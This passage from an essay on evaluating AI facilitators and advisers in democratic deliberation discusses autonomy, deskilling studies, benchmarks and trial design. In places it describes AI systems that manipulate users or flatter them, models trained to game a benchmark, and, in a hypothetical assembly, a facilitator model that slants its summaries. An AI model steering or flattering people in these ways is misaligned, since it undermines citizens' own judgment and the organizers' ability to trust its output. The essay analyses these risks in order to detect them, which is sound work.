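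The claim that human deliberation preserves autonomy also needs evidence. Hewitt and colleagues call Deliberative Polls "plausibly autonomy-preserving" on the grounds that participants change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse. The pooled evidence from 21 polls does not establish that participants change their minds this way. A chatbot that failed a test of autonomy might therefore be no worse than a Deliberative Poll that nobody had tested in the same way.

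### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe draws on Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation should not be organized around the goal of consensus.

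Palomo Hernández explains that Habermas separates communicative action, in which people are willing to reach agreement, from strategic action, in which they only want to impose a position. Suppose a landlord and a tenant argue about rent control and still disagree. They have deliberated if either could have convinced the other. If they instead sign a joint statement because each expects to gain from it, they have only bargained. A system that optimizes for endorsement would rate the signed statement a success and the unresolved argument a failure.

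According to the argument against the Habermas Machine, an agreement has democratic authority only if it arises from people's own exchange of reasons. Users of the machine never answer one another, so their agreement would have no such authority. Palomo Hernández adds that the system treats people's preferences as fixed data and searches for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer.

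The first premise is too strong, because an election result has authority even though no voter has to give a reason. Revel and Pénigaud say that voting makes equality concrete and transparent, since everyone can see that each vote counts once. Authority can therefore come from a procedure that people understand. A language model's output can't gain authority this way, because nobody can easily check how the model weighed a thousand written opinions.

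A weaker version of the premise fits Habermas's theory better. Habermas describes two tracks of democratic politics. In informal public discussion, people raise problems and arguments, while parliaments and courts make binding decisions and have to justify them. An AI mediator's statement needs no authority on the informal track, so the process argument is a much weaker objection to a draft meant for further debate than to a statement that settles a dispute.

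The claim that participants exchange no reasons is also only partly true. Some reasons reach them through the software, because they read a statement built from other people's opinions and can object to it. They can then weigh those reasons in their own minds, which the political theorist Robert Goodin calls "deliberation within". Revel and Pénigaud concede that private mediation cannot create a group that acts together. Members of a citizens' assembly can claim their proposals as their own work and take responsibility for them.

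*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes linking each clause of an AI-generated group statement to the contributions behind it and letting participants dispute clauses that misrepresent them. To test a link, the system would delete one contribution and regenerate the clause. If a clause about disabled parking stays the same without a participant's comment, that comment probably did not produce it. This would help people find out whose reasons shaped the text, but not whether those reasons convinced anyone.

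### Skills that people stop practicing

Saura García (2025) argues in *Synthetification of public opinion* that generative AI fosters a "synthetic public opinion", in which artificial content outweighs real content, opinions become data, and communication between citizens breaks down. Jäske and colleagues cite the paper for the concern that AI could erode epistemic autonomy and replace human communication with algorithmic opinion formation.

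Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that citizens' assemblies build "deliberative muscles", the thinking skills, attitudes and relationships people need to govern themselves together. In their view, people keep these capacities only by using them, so if AI removes the difficult parts of deliberation, the process will run more smoothly but people will become less able to take part in democratic life.

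The best evidence for this argument comes from other kinds of tasks. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use an external aid, such as a notebook or a phone, to make a task less demanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments, each with 172 people, in which offloading improved immediate performance but worsened performance on a surprise memory test.

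In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested whether help from AI makes people worse at working alone. In the first experiment, Americans practiced fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which could give them the answers. Everyone then tried three more problems unaided. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

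Some of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues selected people for the analysis. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could get answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment, they selected people by a test before practice began. The gap fell to six percentage points (71% against 77%, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment found similar harm in reading comprehension.

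The table shows how people in the second experiment did on the unaided problems, depending on how they said they had used the AI.

| Use of AI during practice | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The harm seems to come from asking the AI for answers, but people chose for themselves how to use it. Those who ignored it did better than the control group, even though they can hardly have learned anything from a chatbot they didn't use. The groups probably differed in motivation or ability in ways the short pretest missed. The experiments also lasted about 15 minutes, so they are better evidence that people missed out on practice than that they lost an existing skill.

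The month-long study by Rani and colleagues tested a skill closer to politics, spotting fake news. They reported a decline in people's unaided accuracy straight after a session with the AI, but accuracy before the AI replied did not change significantly over the month. A real loss of skill should have lowered both. Each test also had only four new items, so the evidence that the AI made people worse at spotting fake news is weak.

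Offloading does not always weaken skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which side of a ballot measure to support can leave the whole judgment to it.

The timing of AI help matters too. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a model gained the most on a later unaided task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had let an AI answer one question let it answer the next one 69.7% of the time. Feedback designed to make them reflect on their own learning reduced this rate to 55.9%.

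The dependence argument therefore remains plausible but unproven for political deliberation. It also applies much more to some uses of AI than to others. Someone who attends only one Deliberative Poll will not lose the ability to argue because software managed the speaking queue, but a person who asks a chatbot for an opinion every time a political question comes up could lose much more practice in reasoning about politics.

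### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

People may also defer to an AI because they believe that machines are impartial. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra warns that this belief could lead people to treat the system as an objective arbiter and examine its statements less critically. Cohen and Kugelberg raise the same concern about the Habermas Machine. The argument holds only if people see the system as neutral, this makes them less critical, and the system is not neutral.

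The evidence for the first argument is mixed, as the study of health conspiracy beliefs showed. On the second, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 real uses of AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is only a correlation, and confident users may have had easier tasks that needed less checking. The third argument is the best supported, given the default stances Röttger and colleagues found.

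Deference can be compatible with autonomy. A voter who has found a chatbot's answers to match the official guide 50 times has some reason to trust the next one, and a much better reason than a voter who trusts it because computers don't belong to parties. Adding explanations to an AI's advice may not correct misplaced trust, since research that Rani and colleagues review found that explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance and can increase it by making the advice seem more authoritative.

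Participants in a Deliberative Poll hear experts disagree, so they have to decide which one makes the better case instead of deferring to expertise. A single chatbot that presents both sides in the same confident voice gives its users less reason to make that judgment.

### Designs that leave the reasoning to the person

An AI adviser can also strengthen autonomy by widening the range of reasons a person considers. Someone whose friends all oppose a housing project may hear the case for it only from a chatbot. The bot that suggested missing arguments to discussion groups did this on a small scale, and Li and colleagues' reflection aid was designed for a similar purpose.

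Revel and Pénigaud propose a larger version, which they call AI Reflectors. A person writes an opinion, and a language model prompts the person to clarify or justify it. The model can also supply facts, testimonies and counterarguments, including on request. The system then summarizes what everyone wrote, including the disagreements it cannot resolve. The summary has no standing until citizens have considered it and decided whether they recognize it as their own.

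Such a design avoids the pressure to produce one agreed statement, but it can still steer people. If the model asks supporters of a rent cap about housing shortages but never asks opponents about evictions, the questions are slanted as a set, even if each one is fair. Revel and Pénigaud themselves see a risk that the AI will interfere with people's thinking or that people will rely on it too much.

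Endorsement is not a complete safeguard either. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on AI writing assistance suggests that a person can sincerely approve a text that misrepresents them, especially if it is well written.

### How to test for autonomy

Nobody can observe autonomy directly, but each concern implies something researchers can measure. The table lists four tests, along with studies that have come close to carrying them out.

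| Test | Closest measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can people state their reasons for changing and the best reasons against? | Hewitt and colleagues collected written explanations of whether the chat had changed people's views. Li and colleagues asked how well people understood the other side. | Feeling that one understands the other side is different from being able to state its case. |
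| Do people endorse the change once they know how it came about? | Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the writing assistant's bias afterwards, and the shift remained. | People may keep an attitude without approving of how they acquired it. |
| Does the change respond to contrary evidence? | Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected an AI's false claims, and belief fell to below its starting point. | The test concerned conspiracy theories, not policy. |
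| Do people reason as well later without the tool? | Liu and colleagues found worse performance in fractions and reading. | Political reasoning may respond differently. |

Researchers could score the written explanations for whether they give a reason or only report a feeling. To test knowledge of the opposing case, they could ask a supporter of a wealth tax to write the best argument against it, then mix that text with arguments by real opponents. If other opponents rate it as highly as their own side's arguments, the supporter understands the opposing case. Someone who can only repeat the chatbot's summary might still pass, so a follow-up question about a point the chat did not cover would make the test harder to fake.

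The disclosure test is easy to misread because the same result can mean different things. Warnings made little difference in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's dialogues or with the biased writing assistants. This is reassuring for the dialogues, because people had heard evidence that was good whatever the AI's purpose. The writing assistants' users had no comparable argument to rely on, so the persistence of their new attitudes suggests that disclosure failed to restore their judgment. Researchers therefore need to ask people whether they still hold the new opinion after disclosure, and why.

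People who weigh reasons should reconsider an opinion when they learn that a claim they relied on is false. Suppose a chatbot tells people that a new tram line will cost £900 million, when the true figure is £300 million, and they come to oppose it. Those who opposed it because of the cost should reconsider when they learn the true figure, but those who opposed it mainly because of the noise need not. A good test would correct some of the claims people heard but not others, and check whether opinions changed only among those who had relied on the corrected claims.

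The test of later reasoning would take the longest. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss several political proposals with a chatbot, with other citizens or with nobody, then bring them back a month later to discuss a new proposal without AI. Raters unaware of the group assignments would score how well each participant justified their views and answered objections. If the chatbot group did worse than the group that had discussed the proposals with nobody, that would be direct evidence of dependence. If it did better than that group but worse than the citizen discussion group, people would have learned something from the chatbot, but less than from human discussion.

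## Which measures should serve as the standard

Organizers who use an AI facilitator, mediator or adviser have to decide in advance which results count as success. A bad system could score well on most available measures. The most ambitious proposal is to judge an AI by whether it changes opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll on the same questions.

### Deliberative Polls as a yardstick

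People who disagree about a policy can still accept this standard. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax may disagree about whether a chatbot should make the tax more popular, but they might agree that a random sample, a briefing vetted by both sides and questions to opposing experts are a fair way to find out what the public would think after deliberating. Hewitt and colleagues therefore call Deliberative Polls procedurally legitimate.

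A simpler standard that required a chatbot to leave opinions unchanged would penalize it for correcting a user's mistake about who would pay the tax. Another that checked its answers for neutral wording would not show how they affect readers. Comparison with a poll measures the chatbot's actual influence and allows that some of it may be good. In DeliberationBench, the match with the polls also held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion, so it did not come from only one side.

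The main objection is that a poll's legitimacy comes from how people reached their opinions, while the benchmark compares only the opinions themselves. If a judge correctly guessed what a jury would decide, the defendant still would not have had a jury trial. A chatbot can move people in the same direction as the poll by citing an invented statistic.

The polls are also imprecise. The smallest of the four behind DeliberationBench had 393 American participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on that poll's average shift is about ±0.3 points, so a small divergence from it means little. Another fair-minded board might have made different choices in writing each briefing, and the results go out of date as facts and attitudes change. Hewitt and colleagues add that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American.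 People in other countries may not share the standard's assumptions about good influence.

A better adviser might also rightly diverge from a poll. Suppose a 2021 poll raised support for hydrogen heating, and engineers later found that it costs twice the figure in the briefing. An up-to-date chatbot would probably lower support and so score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences one by one. That is sensible, but the investigators would have to judge which side had the better reasons, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

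Publishing the questions and results creates another problem, because developers can then train a model to reproduce the results. The easiest way might be to steer users towards the poll's answer on each proposal. Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target, but they can't stop anyone. Organizers could make this harder by testing models on a new poll's questions before publishing its results.

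The benchmark is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems than for scoring chatbots. A large divergence is a good reason to read the transcripts, especially if it benefits the company that makes the model. A close match should not count in a chatbot's favor, because a slanted chatbot could achieve it too.

### How a bad system could score well

The table covers two bad systems. One is manipulative and moves people towards a chosen conclusion by any means that work. The other is agreeable, telling individuals they are right and praising any compromise a group reaches.

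| Measure | Could a manipulative system score well? | Could an agreeable system score well? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, if the test leaves out facts that hurt its case | Hardly, since flattery teaches nothing | Alone, as evidence of learning |
| Opinion change | Yes, easily | Sometimes, by hardening existing views | Report only |
| Convergence | Yes, by moving everyone to one position | Yes, in groups | Report only |
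| Partisan gap | Yes, by moving one party | Yes, in groups | Report only |
| Opinion mixing | Yes, if some people are easier to persuade | Hardly, since people keep their order | In combination |
| Discourse Quality Index (DQI) | Yes, with polite and one-sided reasons | Yes, on respect and constructiveness | In combination |
| Equality of voice | Yes, since equal time does not prevent steering | Yes | In combination, as a minimum |
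| Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | Yes, by giving everyone the same reasons | Yes, by giving people reasons for what they already want | In combination |
| Satisfaction | Yes, if people do not notice | Yes, very easily | Report only |
| Persistence | Yes, if a false belief lasts | Yes, since unchanged opinions are stable | In combination with knowledge |

Knowledge comes closest to being a sufficient measure on its own. A manipulative system could still do well on a knowledge test by teaching only the true facts that favor one side, so each side should write half of the questions. Participants should also answer them without AI.

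Opinion change, convergence and the partisan gap have no correct value. An AI could close the partisan gap, for example, by talking one party's supporters out of a well-founded position. A smaller gap is still the most tempting target, because so many people dislike polarization. Organizers should publish all three figures, since they are the main result of a mini-public, but set no pass mark for them.

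An agreeable adviser cannot easily produce opinion mixing, because people who only grow surer of their views mostly keep their rank order. But a manipulative system can produce plenty, because the people it persuades will move past those it doesn't in the ranking.

Good conversation can also hide a lack of disagreement. In Flechtner's simulations, the groups of language models that scored so well on discussion began with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Flechtner therefore requires good discussion, gains in shared reasoning, and diversity. A system must meet all three criteria to count as deliberating, though meeting them does not prove that it deliberates. This is better than averaging the scores, because a high score for politeness could then offset one-sided reasoning.

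The DRI has a less obvious loophole, because it can rise even when nobody has heard the other side. Suppose residents have mixed views about the noise, jobs and emissions that a new runway would bring. If a chatbot gives supporters the standard arguments for the runway and opponents the standard arguments against it, each person's views on these issues will fit their policy preference better, and the DRI will rise.

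Random answers can also produce a respectable DRI. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated groups whose members answered at random. The average score was about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100, because the index treats two correlations near zero as consistent. A corrected version gave 0.13 and −0.09, and it hardly changed the results of real deliberations. For example, the final score of one in Winterthur, Switzerland, was 0.52 instead of 0.54. But the formula as printed cannot lower a score, because it shrinks the distances that count against a group. Evaluators should therefore check the accompanying software before relying on the correction. They should also simulate random answers to their own survey.

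Equality of voice is a minimum requirement. If women speak much less with an AI facilitator than with a human one, the AI facilitator should fail the standard even if it does well on other measures. Speaking time does not apply to an AI mediator that only collects written opinions. Tessler and colleagues argue that such a system should instead predict everyone's preferences equally accurately. Organizers can check this by comparing predicted and actual rankings separately for different groups, such as people writing in a second language.

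Satisfaction is the worst measure to reward. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators shifted the money. Organizers should still ask about satisfaction, because complaints can reveal faults and unhappy people may not return.

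Organizers should reward lasting knowledge but not lasting opinion change, because a lasting change of opinion can be for the worse. A false belief that lasts a year does more harm than one that fades in a week.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparison with a survey-only control group measures the effect of the whole event but cannot isolate the AI's contribution. If two groups deliberate on different topics, as in the Norwegian poll, each can serve as the other's control, and everyone who agrees to take part gets to deliberate.

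For an online forum that would otherwise have no moderator, the right comparison is with unfacilitated groups. Those groups should still have a speaking queue or an on-screen reminder, because these cost almost nothing.

Organizers who want to replace human moderators need to compare the AI with trained moderators, preferably many of them, so that the result is less likely to depend on one unusually good or bad moderator. Honest organizers will also tell participants when an AI is moderating. This label may lower expectations, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, but participants would also see it in practice, so the comparison should include its effect.

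The last comparison is between different models. If the same model facilitates all 45 groups in an experiment, the experiment has tested only one facilitator. If groups with one model end up more favorable to a policy than groups with another, at least one of the models has probably steered its groups.

Changing a model's instructions may also change which way it steers a group. In Parisi and colleagues' first study, groups with a minimally instructed Gemini facilitator gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without AI did. In the second study, Gemini had more detailed instructions, and its clearest effect was to reduce the share that went to the Global Fund for Women. The first result is less certain because the groups without AI used for comparison came from the second study. Still, organizers should test the exact model and instructions they plan to use, and test again if they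 change either.

Comparing models with one another cannot reveal a slant they all share. Researchers need comparison groups with human moderators or a simple speaking queue to detect it.

### Showing that an automated moderator is no worse

In an earlier version of the Finnish paper, Herne, Grönlund and their co-authors predicted that the three forms of deliberation would not differ in how much people learned or changed their opinions. An ordinary significance test cannot confirm this prediction, because it only checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A small enough experiment will rarely rule that out, even when the forms do differ.

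A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The organizers first choose a margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. They then have to show that the automated moderator is not worse than a human by that much.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on a knowledge test is 20 percentage points, that is 4 points. The number of people needed also depends on two risks. A one-sided 5% test means that a moderator who is worse by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing. The test is one-sided because nobody minds if the automated moderator turns out to be better. A power of 80% means that a moderator who is exactly as good as a human has an 80% chance of passing. An arm is the set of people assigned to one kind of moderator, and each arm needs:

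2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 310 people

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The 2 accounts for random error in both arms. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of people needed.

This formula assumes that people are independent, but members of a discussion group influence one another. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between groups. If it is 0.05 and each group has ten members, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. Each arm then needs about 450 people in 45 groups. If the same human moderator leads several groups, the number rises further, because those groups tend to resemble each other.

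With a margin of 0.2 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, an equally good moderator has only about a 56% chance of passing a trial the size of Herne and Grönlund's, which had about 235 people in each online arm. A margin of about 0.28 would raise that chance to 80%.

People also drop out. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish organizers assigned 266 people to the platform, but the results include only 237. At that rate, an organizer who needs 450 people per arm would need to assign about 505. Adjusting for what people knew at the start reduces the number needed by about a quarter if scores before and after have a correlation of 0.5.

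A "no worse" standard makes sense for knowledge but not for opinions, since a larger rise in support for a fuel tax is neither better nor worse than a smaller one. To show that two moderators lead to the same opinions, researchers have to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. That takes about 430 people per arm, or about 620 per arm if they deliberate in groups of ten.

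Statistics cannot determine the margin. Kaisa Herne told Lovio that automated online discussion is considerably cheaper, so a government might accept a small loss of quality to include ten times as many people. It should set the margin before it sees the results.

A badly run trial can make two moderators look equal. If participants skip half the sessions, neither moderator will have much effect, so the difference between them will be close to zero. The average person assigned to the platform in Finland spent about 3.5 of the scheduled 5.8 hours there, by Gelauff and colleagues' figures. A non-inferiority trial therefore also needs a survey-only control group, to show that the human-moderated groups learned something.

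### A plan for one assembly

Imagine a coastal region of three million people that has to choose between building a sea wall and paying households to move inland. Its government wants to know whether AI facilitators could replace trained moderators in a weekend assembly.

The organizers randomly divide the people who accept the invitation into four arms of 528. Three arms talk in 48 groups of eleven each, one arm with human moderators, one with AI facilitators and one with only a speaking queue. People in the fourth arm answer the surveys and get a place at a later event. Each human moderator leads one group, and each of three AI models leads 16. If dropout is like Finland's, about 470 people per arm will finish. If one in 45 people accepts, as in Finland, the organizers have to send about 95,000 invitations. A smaller region could pool the results of several assemblies or accept a wider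 margin.

All the groups that deliberate receive the same briefing and hear the same experts. The organizers publish these rules before the event:

| Question | Measure | Comparison | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people learn as much? | 12 factual questions, six from each side | AI with human moderators | Rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations |
| Was the discussion as good? | DQI of participants' own words, scored by people who do not know the arm | AI with human moderators | Rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations |
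| Did the AI add anything? | The same DQI scores | AI with the speaking queue | Score significantly higher |
| Did everyone have a say? | Speaking time by sex, education and first language | AI with human moderators | No group's share falls by more than a tenth |
| Did the AI steer? | Average support for the wall | Each model with the other two, the human moderators and the queue | Investigate a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and exclude the model if its messages explain it |
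| Did the learning last? | 12 new questions after six months | AI with the survey-only group | Score significantly higher |
| How did opinions change? | Average, spread, partisan gap, opinion mixing and DRI | All arms | Publish, with no pass mark |
| Did people like it? | Satisfaction | All arms except the survey-only group | Publish, with no pass mark |

The AI has to pass every test, so adding tests doesn't give a bad system more chances to succeed by luck, but it does make a good system more likely to fail. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each of two tests and the results are independent, it will pass both only 64% of the time.

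Comparisons between individual models are less precise. With about 157 people per model, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The organizers therefore also give all three models the same recorded discussions and ask raters from both sides which arguments each model's summaries leave out. This requires no additional participants.

Suppose the human-moderated groups learn much more than the survey-only group, and the AI groups learn 0.05 standard deviations less than the human-moderated ones. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.08. Its lower end is the limit for a one-sided 5% test, so the AI narrowly passes. The AI groups' discussions are as good as those with human moderators and score 0.25 standard deviations higher than those with only a queue (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). Speaking time is just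 as even. Participants rate the AI half a point out of ten higher than the human moderators, but this rating does not count in its favor.

However, groups with the third model end up half a standard deviation more favorable to the wall than groups with the other two models, which on average match the human-moderated and queue groups. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The raters find that the third model's summaries regularly include the cost of moving households but omit the cost of maintaining the wall.

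Under the published rules, the organizers exclude the third model and repeat the tests. The estimated loss of knowledge is still 0.05, but with fewer people the interval reaches a loss of 0.19, just inside the margin. The other two models pass, pending the test after six months. The government receives the assembly's opinions on the wall both with and without the third model's groups, so it can see how much that model affected the result.
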